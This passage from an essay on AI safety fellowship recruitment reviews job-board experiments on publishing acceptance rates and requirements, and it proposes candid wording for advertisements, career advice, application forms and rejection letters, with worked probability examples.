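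Gee thought the better explanation was that any extra information about a job makes people more comfortable applying. If so, the information should matter most to people who dislike uncertainty or have little experience. The results fit this fairly well. Completed applications rose by 0.21 percentage points among women, while the 0.04-point rise among men was too small to distinguish from no effect. The increase was also larger among newer LinkedIn members. Gee could not tell whether the information made anyone more likely to be hired, because she could match fewer than 3,000 members to a job at a company they had applied to.

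The experiments by Bhole and colleagues, mentioned in the last section, took place on Facebook's job board between March and August 2019. Some job-seekers scrolling through vacancies saw labels such as "Be one of the first to apply" or "21 - 50 applications", while the control group saw none. Total applications rose by 0.59% and shifted towards the vacancies with the fewest applicants.

The appendix to the final version of *Competition Avoidance vs Herding in Job Search* (Fradkin, Bhole and Horton, 2026) gives the effect for each level of competition, using about 29 million observations from the three experiments combined.

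| Earlier applications for the vacancy | Average applications per 10,000 job-seekers | Change due to labels | Change in % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 650 | +23 | +3.5% |
| 5 to 20 | 890 | +3 | +0.3% |
| 21 to 50 | 690 | −1 | −0.1% |
| 51 to 200 | 890 | −7 | −0.8% |
| Over 200 | 210 | −1 | −0.5% |

Only the first and fourth changes are large enough to rule out chance with reasonable confidence. The labels attracted people to vacancies with few applicants more than they deterred them from vacancies with many. Bhole and colleagues detected no difference between men and women.

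The effect on the quietest vacancies ranged from 0.9% in one experiment to 6.4% in another. The researchers checked whether differences in the labels, the users or the state of the job market could explain this variation, and none could. A fellowship that runs a single trial should therefore expect that another programme, or even its own next round, could get a different result.

Bhole and colleagues think LinkedIn's number did not redirect people because members saw it only after they had opened a job. Facebook's users saw the labels while they were comparing jobs. If the researchers are right, a directory that lists the acceptance rates of 20 fellowships side by side would do more to spread applicants across programmes than an acceptance rate on each fellowship's own page, because applicants would see the rates while comparing programmes.

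In a separate survey, the same researchers asked 1,189 people to choose between pairs of invented companies that differed in wages and number of applicants. Respondents tended to prefer the company with fewer applicants. About half of them also saw an AI system's estimate of their chance of an offer, and the number of applicants influenced this group's choices about 43% less. Fradkin and colleagues conclude that job-seekers would rather avoid competition than treat a job's popularity as a sign of quality. The survey also suggests that people partly use the number of applicants to judge their own chances, and rely on it less when they have a better estimate. This supports publishing separate acceptance rates for different kinds of applicant, although the choices were hypothetical.

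### Stating what a job requires

Applicants also need to know how good they have to be. Coffman, Collis and Kulkarni (2021), in *When to Apply?*, describe the decision with a simple model. Let P be the chance of success that someone believes she has. Getting the job is worth A₁ to her, applying and failing leaves her with A₀, and not applying leaves her with A. If applying costs c and she is neutral about risk, she will apply when

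P × A₁ + (1 − P) × A₀ − c ≥ A.

Her estimate of P depends on how able she thinks she is and where she thinks the employer has set the bar. Two equally able people who rate themselves the same may still make different decisions because one imagines a higher bar. If the employer states the bar, people who think they are above it should become more willing to apply, or at least no less, while those who think they are below it have no new reason to apply.

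The researchers first tested this with about 1,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The workers took a test and could then apply for a promotion to harder, better-paid work. Half were told what score they needed. This lowered men's estimates of their own chances by 3.6 percentage points and left women's almost unchanged on average. Among women who had reached the required score, estimates rose by about three points. But stating the score had no clear effect on anyone's willingness to apply, so a fellowship's advertisement might change readers' beliefs without changing what they do.

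A second trial used real jobs. Between August and November 2017, the researchers acted as employers on the freelancing website Upwork. They invited people to apply for either an intermediate job paying $70 or an expert job paying $150. Both jobs would take about an hour. Every invitation said in general terms that the expert job required relevant expertise, shown by education, experience and test scores. Two of the three versions also gave a specific score on one of Upwork's skills tests. One of these invited people with that score to apply for the expert job, and the other said that most successful applicants would probably have a higher score.

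The World Economic Forum's *Women are less likely to apply for jobs they want* reports that 6% of qualified women and 22% of qualified men applied for the expert job when the invitation didn't state the specific score. When it did, 29% of qualified women applied. The published version of the research, *Whether to Apply*, describes the effects on men as mixed.

The jump from 6% to 29% probably overstates the usual effect. Fewer than a quarter of the freelancers had the required score, and the researchers split that group by sex and across three versions, so each percentage describes a small part of the sample. They publicly registered the trial only after finishing it, so nobody can check which comparisons they had planned. Coffman and Collis (2022) later registered a repeat with workers from another website, Prolific. The published paper reports that clearer requirements led more qualified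 women to apply both in a controlled setting and on Upwork.

A larger British trial found a much smaller difference between men and women. In *Gender differences in response to requirements in job adverts*, Nicks, Gesiarz and colleagues (2022) showed an invented advertisement to 10,468 people, most of whom were looking for work or had done so recently. They estimated that men would apply if they met 52.1% of the requirements and women if they met 55.7%. The gap appeared only among less qualified people, apparently because less qualified men had a more generous view of themselves. People often claim that men apply when they meet 60% of the requirements and women only when they meet 100%, but the paper points out that the report behind this claim contains no figures to support it.

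On Upwork, by contrast, the gap was among qualified people. The British trial had a large sample, but participants only said what they would do about a hypothetical job. The Upwork trial recorded real applications for paid work, so it is better evidence about behaviour, even though its groups were small.

Nicks and colleagues also tried to make the requirements clearer. In one version of the advertisement, they replaced "Good leadership skills" with a long description of having managed at least two people or led others towards a goal. Readers did not find this version any less ambiguous, so the trial could not show whether clarity helps. A recruiter can easily make the same mistake by adding detail that still leaves readers unsure whether they qualify. Readers can tell whether they qualify from a test score or from a requirement like "you must have supervised researchers before".

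Some employers try to attract hesitant candidates by softening their requirements instead. Coffman and colleagues describe a trial by Abraham and Stein, who removed optional qualifications from job postings and used milder language for the rest. More people applied, and the women who did were no longer clearly more skilled than the men. Softened requirements don't show applicants how qualified they need to be, and neither does an invitation to "apply even if you don't meet every requirement."

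Applicants may also care about how an employer will judge them. *Discrimination, Rejection, and Willingness to Apply* (Boring, Coffman and colleagues, 2025) reports a large online experiment with a simulated labour market, in which candidates said whether they would apply for a technical coding task. Candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the task were more likely to apply if the recruiter would not see their gender and age. A fellowship that hides names during its first review should say so in its advertisement.

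### Which readers candour discourages

In the Upwork trial, very few qualified women applied for the expert job when the requirements were vague, but many more did when the researchers gave more information. The low initial numbers support the fear, common among opponents of publishing the odds, that capable but modest people will rule themselves out. But the effect of adding information suggests that an advertisement that avoids specifics to keep everyone hopeful may lose those same people.

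None of these trials tested publishing an acceptance rate on its own, so they do not show that it would help. A modest reader who sees a rate of 3.5% learns that few people meet the standard but not what the standard is, and she may imagine it to be even higher than she did before. Until someone tests this, recruiters should publish the rate together with a clear statement of what successful applicants could already do.

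Supporters of candour expect it to help people decide sensibly whether and where to apply. There is reasonable evidence that competition figures can redirect people, since Facebook's users did look for less crowded vacancies, but much less evidence that weaker candidates stay away. Bhole and colleagues found that employers on Facebook were about as likely to view applications from people who had seen the labels as those from the control group. The data on contacts and interviews, though less precise, showed no large fall. This suggests that the labels did not attract many unsuitable applicants, but not that they kept weaker candidates away. On Mechanical Turk, workers who fell short of the required score became less hopeful when they learned what it was, but they were about as willing to apply as before. The overconfident men in the British trial might do the same. A fellowship that publishes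 its requirements should still expect plenty of applications from people who don't meet them.

### Why AI safety applicants may react differently

Hardly any of this research concerns people who, like many applicants for AI safety work, want to help with a problem as well as earn a living. Gee mentions two exceptions. In one, Teach for America, a charity that recruits teachers for American schools, told people it had offered places that 84% of people accept their offers. This made them more likely to accept and more committed to the job. In the other, a researcher called Samek attracted more applicants to an administrative job by presenting it as non-profit work. Both messages made the job sound better, whereas telling applicants that few of them are accepted is bad news.

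Someone who wants to reduce the risk from AI might care less about poor odds than an ordinary job-seeker does, because even a 3% chance of doing something important seems worth a few hours of applying. But she might also care more. An ordinary job-seeker doesn't mind if the runner-up would have done the job just as well, while an altruistic one who sees 600 applicants may decide that she isn't needed, as well as that she is unlikely to be hired. No job board has had reason to study that reaction.

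The decision is also much larger. Coffman and colleagues note that a candidate may have to give up her current position in order to apply, which would make A₀ lower than A. Rearranging their formula gives the lowest chance of success at which she should try:

P ≥ (A − A₀ + c) ÷ (A₁ − A₀).

Suppose an engineer values a place in AI safety at $20,000 more than her present job, counting both money and satisfaction, and spends $200 worth of time on an application. If she can apply while still employed, she loses only that time if she fails, so she should apply if her chance is at least 1%. If she has to resign first and failure would leave her $40,000 worse off, she needs a 67% chance of finding a place somewhere. An acceptance rate of 3.5% should not stop her from applying while employed, but it should make her think very hard before resigning. The job-board trials studied only the first kind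 of decision, so their small effects are weak evidence of how people would react to the odds before they resign.

The level of competition differs too. Half of the jobs that LinkedIn members opened first had 26 or fewer applicants at the time, and three quarters had 68 or fewer, while one AI safety post received 670. Facebook's label for vacancies with over 200 applications is a closer match, and it had no clear effect. But most of those jobs didn't require a degree, and a label that gives the number of applicants leaves readers to guess how many people the employer will hire, whereas "We accept 3.5% of applicants" gives the odds directly.

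### A trial that a fellowship could run

The last section proposed showing the acceptance rate to a randomly chosen half of a fellowship's website visitors, and that test could settle some of these questions. Delfino randomly varied the recruitment messages for social work in Britain, so such tests are practical for jobs that people choose partly to help others.

Each visitor should see the same version whenever she returns. The candid version could add a few sentences to the usual text, such as these, which use invented figures:

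> "Last year 1,000 people applied and 35 got places. Of the 300 applicants who had already completed a research project, 30 got places. Of the other 700, five did."

If the candid version changed who applied, the fellowship would not know whether the overall rate or the two separate rates caused the change. A programme with enough visitors could add a third version that gives only the overall rate. Buckley, Mobbs and colleagues used a similar design in *Implementing realistic job previews and expectation-lowering procedures*, comparing newly hired telemarketers who received a realistic preview, a procedure meant only to lower expectations, both, or neither.

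People who see the usual text still have a right to know the odds before they spend much time applying or resign from a job. The fellowship should show them the same figures as soon as they submit the first short form.

The first form should ask every applicant to guess how many people out of 100 get a place. If both groups give similar answers, applicants probably didn't notice the extra sentences, and the trial provides little evidence about candour. Nicks and colleagues discovered only through a similar question that the wording they meant to be clearer didn't seem clearer to readers.

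The main outcome should be the number of strong applications per 1,000 visitors, not the average score. If the usual text attracts 1,000 applicants, 100 of them strong, and the candid text attracts 600, 80 of them strong, average quality has improved but the fellowship has lost 20 strong candidates. The fellowship should decide beforehand what score counts as strong, and hide from reviewers which version each applicant saw.

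It should also record the total number of applications, the time people spent on them, and the shares of strong applicants who were women or had unusual backgrounds. Six months later, it could ask applicants from both groups whether they had left a job to apply, what else they had applied for, and whether they felt misled.

The trial needs more visitors if the fellowship wants to detect a smaller change. The table gives the sample needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real change at the usual 5% significance level, assuming that one visitor in ten applies and one applicant in ten is strong.

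| Change to detect | Visitors needed for each version |
|---|---|
| 30% fall in all applications | 1,400 |
| 10% fall in all applications | 13,500 |
| 30% fall in strong applications | 14,700 |
| 10% fall in strong applications | 148,000 |

MATS received 2,203 applications for summer 2026. If one in ten visitors to its page applied, about 22,000 people saw it, so a test of two versions of the page would show each to about 11,000 people. MATS could detect a 30% fall in strong applications by combining two application rounds, but it would need more than a dozen rounds to detect a 10% fall.

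Small samples could also make a fellowship too confident. Suppose it received 90 strong applications from people who saw the usual text and 88 from people who saw the odds, close to the result imagined at the end of the last section. The true effect could plausibly be anything from a 27% loss to a 31% gain, so the result would not prove that candour doesn't reduce strong applications. That range may still be narrow enough for a popular programme, which can lose a quarter of its strong applicants and still fill its places.

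Smaller programmes could run the trial through a mailing list, where a larger share of readers are likely to apply. If 5% of recipients would normally send a strong application, the trial would need about 5,700 people in total to detect a 30% fall. BlueDot has enough former students for this, so a fellowship could ask it to send them the two versions. The result would apply mainly to people who already know the field.

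An introductory course would need to measure different outcomes, because it isn't meant to select a few strong people from many. It could show half of its visitors a short paragraph about job prospects when they enrol, and show it to the rest before any session on careers. It would compare how many people in each group enrol and finish. After six months, it could check how accurately each group estimates the odds of finding paid work, and whether anyone has resigned without a job to go to.

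This method cannot help an employer who needs a senior researcher and knows of only five suitable people. She could instead show a draft of the advertisement to a few people who already do this kind of work elsewhere and ask each whether it would have made them less likely to apply.

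## What to tell people at each stage, from advertisement to rejection

Someone reading an advertisement is deciding whether to click on a link, while someone on a career call may be deciding whether to quit their job. They need different figures on job prospects, and they need them while they can still change their minds.

### The advertisement

Pivotal's call for its summer 2026 fellowship is more candid than most. Pivotal told readers that it typically accepts around 3% of applicants, and warned that its own high satisfaction scores "could be easily gamed". It was less informative about careers. It named nine places where alumni had gone on to work, one of which was another fellowship, but readers can't tell how many of the 129 alumni found jobs.

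Many advertisements give only the names:

> "Our alumni work at Google DeepMind, GovAI and the UK's AI Security Institute. If you want a career in AI safety, apply now."

An invented fellowship of about the same size could write:

> "We have 25 places and expect about 800 applications. Most of our fellows had already finished a research project. Of our 130 alumni, 52 had a paid AI safety job a year later. The first form takes under an hour, and you don't need to leave your job to apply."

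The last sentence is for readers who might otherwise resign first. *A plea to the laid off from an ex Googler* gives the same advice in five words, "Apply in parallel, not instead", which is short enough for a poster.

Reviewers can see from the applications whether an advertisement was unclear. If half the applicants have never done a research project, staff could call ten of them and ask whether they missed the sentence about research experience or hoped for an exception. A clearer advertisement would help only those who missed it.

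### The course page

A course page can mislead people about jobs even if it is accurate about the course. "Your fast route into an AI safety career" might be a fair description of what happened to the best students, but someone choosing how to spend 30 hours will read it as a forecast for herself. With invented figures, the provider could replace it with this:

> "This course takes about 30 hours and explains how researchers try to make AI systems safe. It won't qualify you for a job by itself. Of the 400 people who started last spring, 24 had a paid AI safety job six months later, and nine of those already worked in the field when they enrolled. Most students keep their job or stay in their degree program, and we recommend you do too."

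Providers often save information about job prospects for a careers session in the final week. By then, some students have turned down an internship or told their families that they are changing careers. An instructor can learn what students expect by asking them in the first session what they think they will be doing in a year. If half the class expects to have an AI safety job, the instructor should correct them that day and the provider should rewrite the course page.

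### The career call

An adviser can do something that no web page can, which is to estimate one person's chances. Suppose a woman tells him that she plans to apply to ten fellowships, each of which accepts 3.5% of applicants. If she is an average applicant every time and the ten decisions are independent, her chance of at least one offer is

1 − 0.965¹⁰ ≈ 30%.

An average success rate of 3.5% may combine two very different groups of applicants. For example, the average would be 3.5% if a tenth of applicants had a 26% chance each time and everyone else had a 1% chance.

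| Applicants | Chance per application | Chance of at least one offer from ten |
|---|---|---|
| All alike | 3.5% | 30% |
| Strongest tenth | 26% | 95% |
| Everyone else | 1% | 10% |
| Both groups together | 3.5% | 18% |

If 1,000 people each send ten applications and the programmes make 350 offers, the number of people who get an offer depends on how much applicants differ. If they are all equally strong, about 300 people get at least one offer. If a stronger group of 100 gets 260 of the offers, often several each, only about 180 people get any.

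Real applicants don't divide so neatly, but the results of one person's applications are not independent. *Advice to pivot into AI safety is likely miscalibrated*, an essay that models a career change as a gamble, points out that someone who lacks the skills for one job is less likely to have them for the next, because the jobs are similar. She therefore has fewer separate chances than the number of applications she sends.

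Rejections are therefore evidence of an applicant's standing. In the two-group example, an applicant who knows nothing about her own standing begins with a 10% chance of being in the strongest tenth. After five rejections that chance is about 2.5%, and after ten it is 0.6%. In practice she should still lower her estimate, but more slowly than this, because programmes select for different things and make mistakes.

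An adviser who says "It's competitive, but you have a strong profile, so go for it" has given her nothing to revise. He could say instead:

> "These fellowships accept about 3% of applicants. I'd guess your chance is closer to 10% at each, because you've already published an evaluation of a language model, but I haven't checked how accurate my past guesses were. If five of them reject you without an interview, I'd think my estimate was too high."

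At the end of the call, the adviser should ask the candidate to describe her chances and her plan in her own words. If she answers "You said I'd be a good fit", the adviser needs to explain the odds again.

### Before someone resigns

It is safest to get an offer before resigning. *Thoughts on interviewing candidates for AI safety* describes its writer's decision, in about July 2025, to get into a fellowship, quit a job and sell the contents of a flat in South Africa, "hopefully in that order". The writer applied to seven programmes, received several rejections before an acceptance from MATS in mid-November, and handed in notice the following Monday. The four months of uncertainty took up many evenings, but the writer lost no salary.

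Some people can't search properly while employed, or have already lost their jobs. An adviser should go through three things with them, starting with savings. 80,000 Hours' *Why even our readers should save enough to live for 6-24 months* (2015) recommends saving enough to live without work for at least 6 to 12 months, and suggests 12 to 24 months for flexibility. It gives the example of Stephanie, a software engineer who has $8,000 and spends $2,000 a month, so her savings would last four months. They would last eight if she halved her spending by renting out her room, moving in with her partner, and cutting back on meals out, the gym and holidays. To spend a year testing an idea for a company, she would need 18 months' savings, with the extra six months to cover her search for an ordinary job if the idea failed.

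People planning a move into AI safety can easily forget to keep enough savings to look for ordinary work if the move fails. Someone with nine months of savings who expects to need three months to find ordinary work has six months for AI safety. 80,000 Hours' *Making your plan and putting it into action* suggests that an older person changing track might spend one to two years exploring. Hardly anyone with children can pay for that out of savings, so most of the exploring has to happen alongside a job.

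The second thing to give people is a stopping date. An earlier version of the gambling essay, *Advice to pivot into AI safety is reasonably failure prone*, describes Alice, a software engineer who has saved enough to search for six months. A failed search costs her $25,000, or about $4,200 a month. Suppose she sends two applications a month and values success at $70,000. Leaving aside the essay's adjustment for delay, she breaks even if each application has a 3% chance of success, since 2 × 0.03 × $70,000 = $4,200. At those odds, her chance of an offer within six months is only about 31%.

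The break-even chance does not depend on how long her savings last. Every month she pays the same amount for the same two chances, so if the search is a bad bet in the first month, having more savings only lets her lose more. Her estimate of her chances should also fall as rejections arrive. She should therefore choose a date to stop, and perhaps a number of rejections, before she starts, while she can still think calmly. The essay assumes that Alice can return to her old job if she fails, and describes this as optimistic.

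It also advises people to treat a career transition grant as a test, and not to quit their jobs if the funder turns them down. The advice is sound mainly because someone who quits without the grant has to pay for the whole transition herself. One funder's refusal is about as unreliable a measure of her ability as one fellowship's.

Finally, she needs a fallback. 80,000 Hours' *Planning to adapt* calls the backup plan one of the most important features of a career plan. "I can always go back to software" is too vague to be one. The adviser should ask which employers would hire her, when she would contact them, and whether her present employer would agree to unpaid leave. He can then send her a note:

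> "You have nine months of savings. You'll look for AI safety work for six months and keep the other three for an ordinary job search. If you have no offer by 31 March, you'll start applying to software companies on 1 April. You'll ask your manager about unpaid leave before you resign."

The adviser should write to her again after 31 March, whether or not she has been in touch. If several clients have kept searching long past their stopping dates, his calls are probably too encouraging.

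### Pivotal's calculator

A person who has decided against resigning may still wonder whether an application is worth an evening. Pivotal's *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?* offers a calculator for this. It treats an application as a bet and works out its expected value:

chance of acceptance × (stipend + intangible value − forgone income) + £10 − cost of applying.

The stipend includes about £1,500 for travel, accommodation and meals. The intangible value covers everything else a fellow gets or gives, such as contacts, mentoring and the good her research might do. The forgone income is what she would have earned during the fellowship. The £10 is the value of what she learns from applying, and the cost is her hours multiplied by what an hour is worth to her.

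Pivotal gives two invented cases.

| | Student | Early-career professional |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of acceptance | 2% | 10% |
| Stipend and expenses | £7,500 | £7,500 |
| Intangible value | £8,000 | £10,000 |
| Forgone income | £3,000 | £16,000 |
| Cost of applying | £80 | £180 |

For the student, the fellowship is worth £12,500 more than the alternative, so applying is worth 0.02 × £12,500 − £80 + £10 = £180. For the professional, the difference is only £1,500, so applying is worth 0.10 × £1,500 − £180 + £10 = −£20. Applying is worthwhile for the student, even though her chance of getting in is a fifth of the professional's, because she would give up much less to take the fellowship.

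A small change makes the professional's result positive. It rises to £40 if she finishes the application in two hours instead of three, or to £180 if she would receive the higher stipend for senior fellows. Pivotal suggests that people in her position write a short, targeted application.

The result depends most on the intangible value, which is a guess. The professional's result becomes positive once she values the intangibles at more than £10,200, so raising her guess by just over 2% changes the advice. Pivotal tells readers who think AI safety is the most pressing problem that contributing might be worth tens of thousands of "moral pounds" to them. At £30,000, her result is £1,980, and she should apply even if her chance is 1%. The calculation will therefore favour applying for almost anyone who cares deeply about the problem.

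Pivotal says the intangible value is the largest driver of the result and very hard to estimate, and it warns readers not to treat one fellowship as their only way to do good. But a reader who includes the good her research would do should count only what she would add beyond the person who would otherwise get the place. *Advice to pivot into AI safety is reasonably failure prone* makes this correction in its model, while Pivotal's formula leaves it to the reader.

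The formula can also undervalue applying to Pivotal, because it assumes that an applicant would accept an offer that left her worse off. If the professional put no value on the intangibles, the formula would give −£1,020, but she would actually decline the offer and lose only the £170 that applying had cost her. The calculator should replace the bracket with zero whenever it is negative.

The closing advice is lopsided. Readers whose result is "don't apply" should consider whether it feels wrong, and if it does, follow their gut and apply. Readers whose result is "apply" but who feel unsure should trust the numbers. Whenever the calculator and the reader disagree, she ends up applying. Pivotal does describe someone who probably shouldn't apply, with a 1% chance, a strong alternative and doubts about the career. A fairer instruction would be the same for both results:

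> "Find the guess that would have to change to reverse your answer, and by how much. Then decide whether you believe it."

One clear benefit of the exercise was that Pivotal learned how much of the burden on applicants was time. For its summer 2026 round, it cut each mentor's section of the form from as much as 90 minutes to between 15 and 30, which helps everyone who applies, including the 97% who don't get in.

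### A discouraged reader's objections

The reader whose discouragement had prompted Pivotal's post replied that they were already sending as many applications as they had energy for, so applying to Pivotal meant not applying somewhere else. An application with better odds might lead to an interview, which teaches an applicant far more than a rejection without feedback. Several applications with good odds might also produce offers at about the same time, letting the applicant compare them.

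Pivotal's author answered that most applicants don't spend all their time applying, and that the price they put on an hour of their time already accounts for much of the objection. The author thought it more important to estimate correctly what applicants would otherwise do during the fellowship, which lasts over 100 times as long as the application. That comparison exaggerates the difference, because it ignores the chance of rejection. The fellowship's nine weeks come to about 360 hours, but an applicant with a 3.5% chance of getting in should expect to spend only about 13 hours on it, compared with three hours on the application.

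The reader also pointed out that a rejection is demotivating. The author replied that people could allow for this by changing the hourly value they put on their time. Someone who earns £50 an hour but enjoys applying might enter £5, and an unemployed person who hates it might enter £200. This works mathematically, and at £200 an hour the student's £180 becomes a loss of £540. But most people asked what their time is worth will enter their wage, so the calculator should explain beside the box that the figure can also reflect how they feel about applying.

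On another point, the author fully agreed that readers who count the fellowship's intangible value must also count that of their current job, and offered to add a note.

The reader suspected that a few applicants have a substantial chance and most have almost none, as in the two-group example above. This was their best objection, and it got no direct answer. If the professional's chance is 1% instead of 10%, her expected loss grows from £20 to £155. Pivotal advises people to compare themselves with past fellows, but adds that these have ranged from first-semester undergraduates to engineers with decades of experience, so nearly anyone could find a fellow to identify with.

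When asked whether fellowships were getting more competitive, the author guessed that acceptance rates had stayed roughly constant for two years because places had grown with interest. Pivotal went from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025. The same may not be true of other programmes. In a comment on *Apply to the Cambridge ERA AI Winter 2026 Fellowship*, a rejected applicant had heard that over 3,000 people applied for 30 places, which would be an acceptance rate of about 1%. The discouraged reader was still unsure at the end of the exchange but thought they might apply anyway.

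### The application form

Applicants need to know how much work lies ahead by the time they open the form. The applicant who recorded 22 hours on MATS spent 17.5 on the Astra fellowship and 3.5 on ERA. *Thoughts on interviewing candidates for AI safety* asks programmes to state at the start how many rounds there are, when each is due and how long it takes. It argues that unclear timetables favour candidates with plenty of free time over the best ones.

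Deadlines have a similar effect. Several fellowships set theirs for the same weekend, and the writer recommends allowing two weekends for each round so that people with full-time jobs can keep up. Programmes could also publish their list of mentors early, since an applicant who spends 20 minutes reading about each of ten mentors needs more than three hours before starting to write.

Many forms tell applicants very little:

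> "Applications close on 3 May. We will invite shortlisted candidates to further stages."

The applicant who recorded the hours also believed that about 20% of ERA's applicants reached the second round, 3% the last interview and 1% an offer. These are an applicant's figures and not ERA's, but a programme with similar numbers could write:

> "Last year 3,000 people applied. We asked 600 of them to record a short answer, interviewed 90 and offered places to 30. The form takes about two hours, the recording half an hour and the interview an hour. We will write to you after each round, on 22 May, 12 June and 3 July. We can't give feedback on the form."

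Rates for each round show an applicant that most rejections come before the interview and, if she reaches the interview, that her chance has risen from 1% to about a third. *Advice to pivot into AI safety is reasonably failure prone* suggests that employers also break these figures down by type of work and seniority, so that a lawyer doesn't have to judge her prospects by those of recent computer science graduates.

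A programme can check its own records for signs that the form takes too long. If 60% of employed applicants withdraw between the first and second rounds but only 20% of students do, the programme is partly selecting people for how much free time they have.

### The rejection letter

Most applicants' last contact with a programme is a rejection, and some programmes handle it carelessly. One invited every applicant to its second stage, wrote to the unsuccessful ones an hour later to withdraw the invitation, and rejected them again the following week.

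A review of fellowship rejection letters, updated in September 2026, found that nearly all encouraged people to apply again. Almost half recommended BlueDot, which is frustrating advice for someone who has already taken its courses. A few offered no feedback or resources. The best letters were tailored to the applicant. ML4Good has seven versions of its letter, including one for people who applied to the wrong stream and one for the overqualified, whom it invites to teach. MATS gave an applicant who had reached its third round long, personal feedback on a work test, much of it written by an AI model.

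The same reviewer then published *AI Fellowship Rejection Letter Templates and Lessons*, which includes two letters written for a new fellowship in Lisbon. One tells applicants who narrowly missed a place that they were among the strongest, explains what the programme looks for, and invites them to a hackathon. The other is for applicants who were far from acceptance and need much more preparation.

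The near-miss letter is good, but the long-shot letter tells applicants whom the programme has judged to be far from ready that "we've had to turn away people we'd have been glad to work with". That may be true, but the recipient will assume that she is one of them. She may apply again in six months with much the same application, when the reviewers already know that she needs something quite different. SPAR's website similarly warns that SPAR often has more strong applicants than places and that "the difference between accepted and rejected candidates can be small". This is helpful as general information before anyone applies, but it would mislead someone in the bottom tenth if it appeared in her rejection letter.

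The writer of *Thoughts on interviewing candidates for AI safety* received several letters of the flattering kind:

> "We were impressed by your profile."

The writer found them hollow, and argued that a programme that means the compliment should be willing to write a letter of recommendation. The letter would name the applicant's strengths and weaknesses, explain why the programme had no place for her, and suggest that other fellowships fast-track her. These letters would take much longer to write than a rejection, but they could save the next programme from having to assess the same person from scratch. The writer doubts they will become normal unless large programmes such as MATS start sending them.

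For a near miss at a programme with 25 places, the letter could read:

> "We ranked you 31st of 800 applicants and would have liked to work with you. Your research proposal was excellent, but we chose people who had already run experiments of their own. We hope you'll apply again in January. If you agree, we'll recommend you to two other programmes now."

Someone much further down the list needs a different letter:

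> "About 800 people applied for 25 places, and our reviewers scored your application in the lower half. They spent ten minutes on it and may have misjudged you. Nearly all our fellows had finished a research project, and we didn't find one in your application. We suggest finishing one before you apply again, and we advise against leaving a job to do it."

Programmes should make weaker claims in early rejections than in late ones, because they know less about the applicant. One employer advised people rejected without an interview to conclude that they clearly weren't ready. A mentor who selects MATS fellows disagreed. He had found CVs a very noisy guide, and regularly accepted people who looked mediocre on paper but did well on his ten-hour task. A programme can report a score after ten minutes with an applicant's form, and explain what was wrong with their work after a ten-hour task.

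Writing individual comments for 800 people would be too much work, and in some countries employers worry that detailed feedback could expose them to discrimination claims. A programme can instead prepare two or three versions of a letter in an afternoon, with each applicant's score band filled in automatically. A year later, it can check who applied again. If people from the lower half returned as often as the near misses, and with no new work to show, the letters probably didn't help them tell which group they were in.

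### Checking what entrants expect

An organisation can find out whether all this wording works by asking people what they expect and then waiting. When someone enrols on a course or starts a fellowship, it should ask her two questions:

> "Of 100 people who start this programme, how many will have a paid AI safety job a year from now?" "What is the chance that you will?"

She needs to ask both questions because they reveal different mistakes. Suppose 100 people start a course and guess, on average, that 35 of them will have such jobs a year later, but only eight do. The course page has given them a false idea of the market. If their average guess had been nine but they gave themselves a 40% chance, they would have understood the page but believed they were exceptional. Better figures wouldn't correct that belief, though a frank instructor might.

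The people who make selection decisions should never see applicants' answers, or everyone will try to sound confident. The organisation also has to trace anyone who doesn't reply to the follow-up a year later, as it would when calculating a placement rate. If eight of 100 people succeed, the long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 15%, so an average guess of 12 is no cause for concern, but 35 is clearly too high.

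Career advisers can check their forecasts in the same way. *Advice to pivot into AI safety is reasonably failure prone* recommends that advice organisations publish Brier scores. To calculate one, the adviser takes the chance he gave each client, subtracts it from 1 if she succeeded or from 0 if she didn't, squares the result, and averages over all clients. Lower scores are better. If he gave ten people a 40% chance and two succeeded, his score is 0.20. If he had told all ten 20%, it would have been 0.16. He should compare his score with the one he would have got by giving everyone the base rate. If his isn't lower, he is offering clients encouragement but no better information about their chances than the base rate would give them.

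Providers can learn more by asking the first question again on the last day of the course. If students arrive guessing that nine in 100 will find jobs and leave guessing 30, the page was honest, and the provider should check what its instructors and guest speakers have been telling them.
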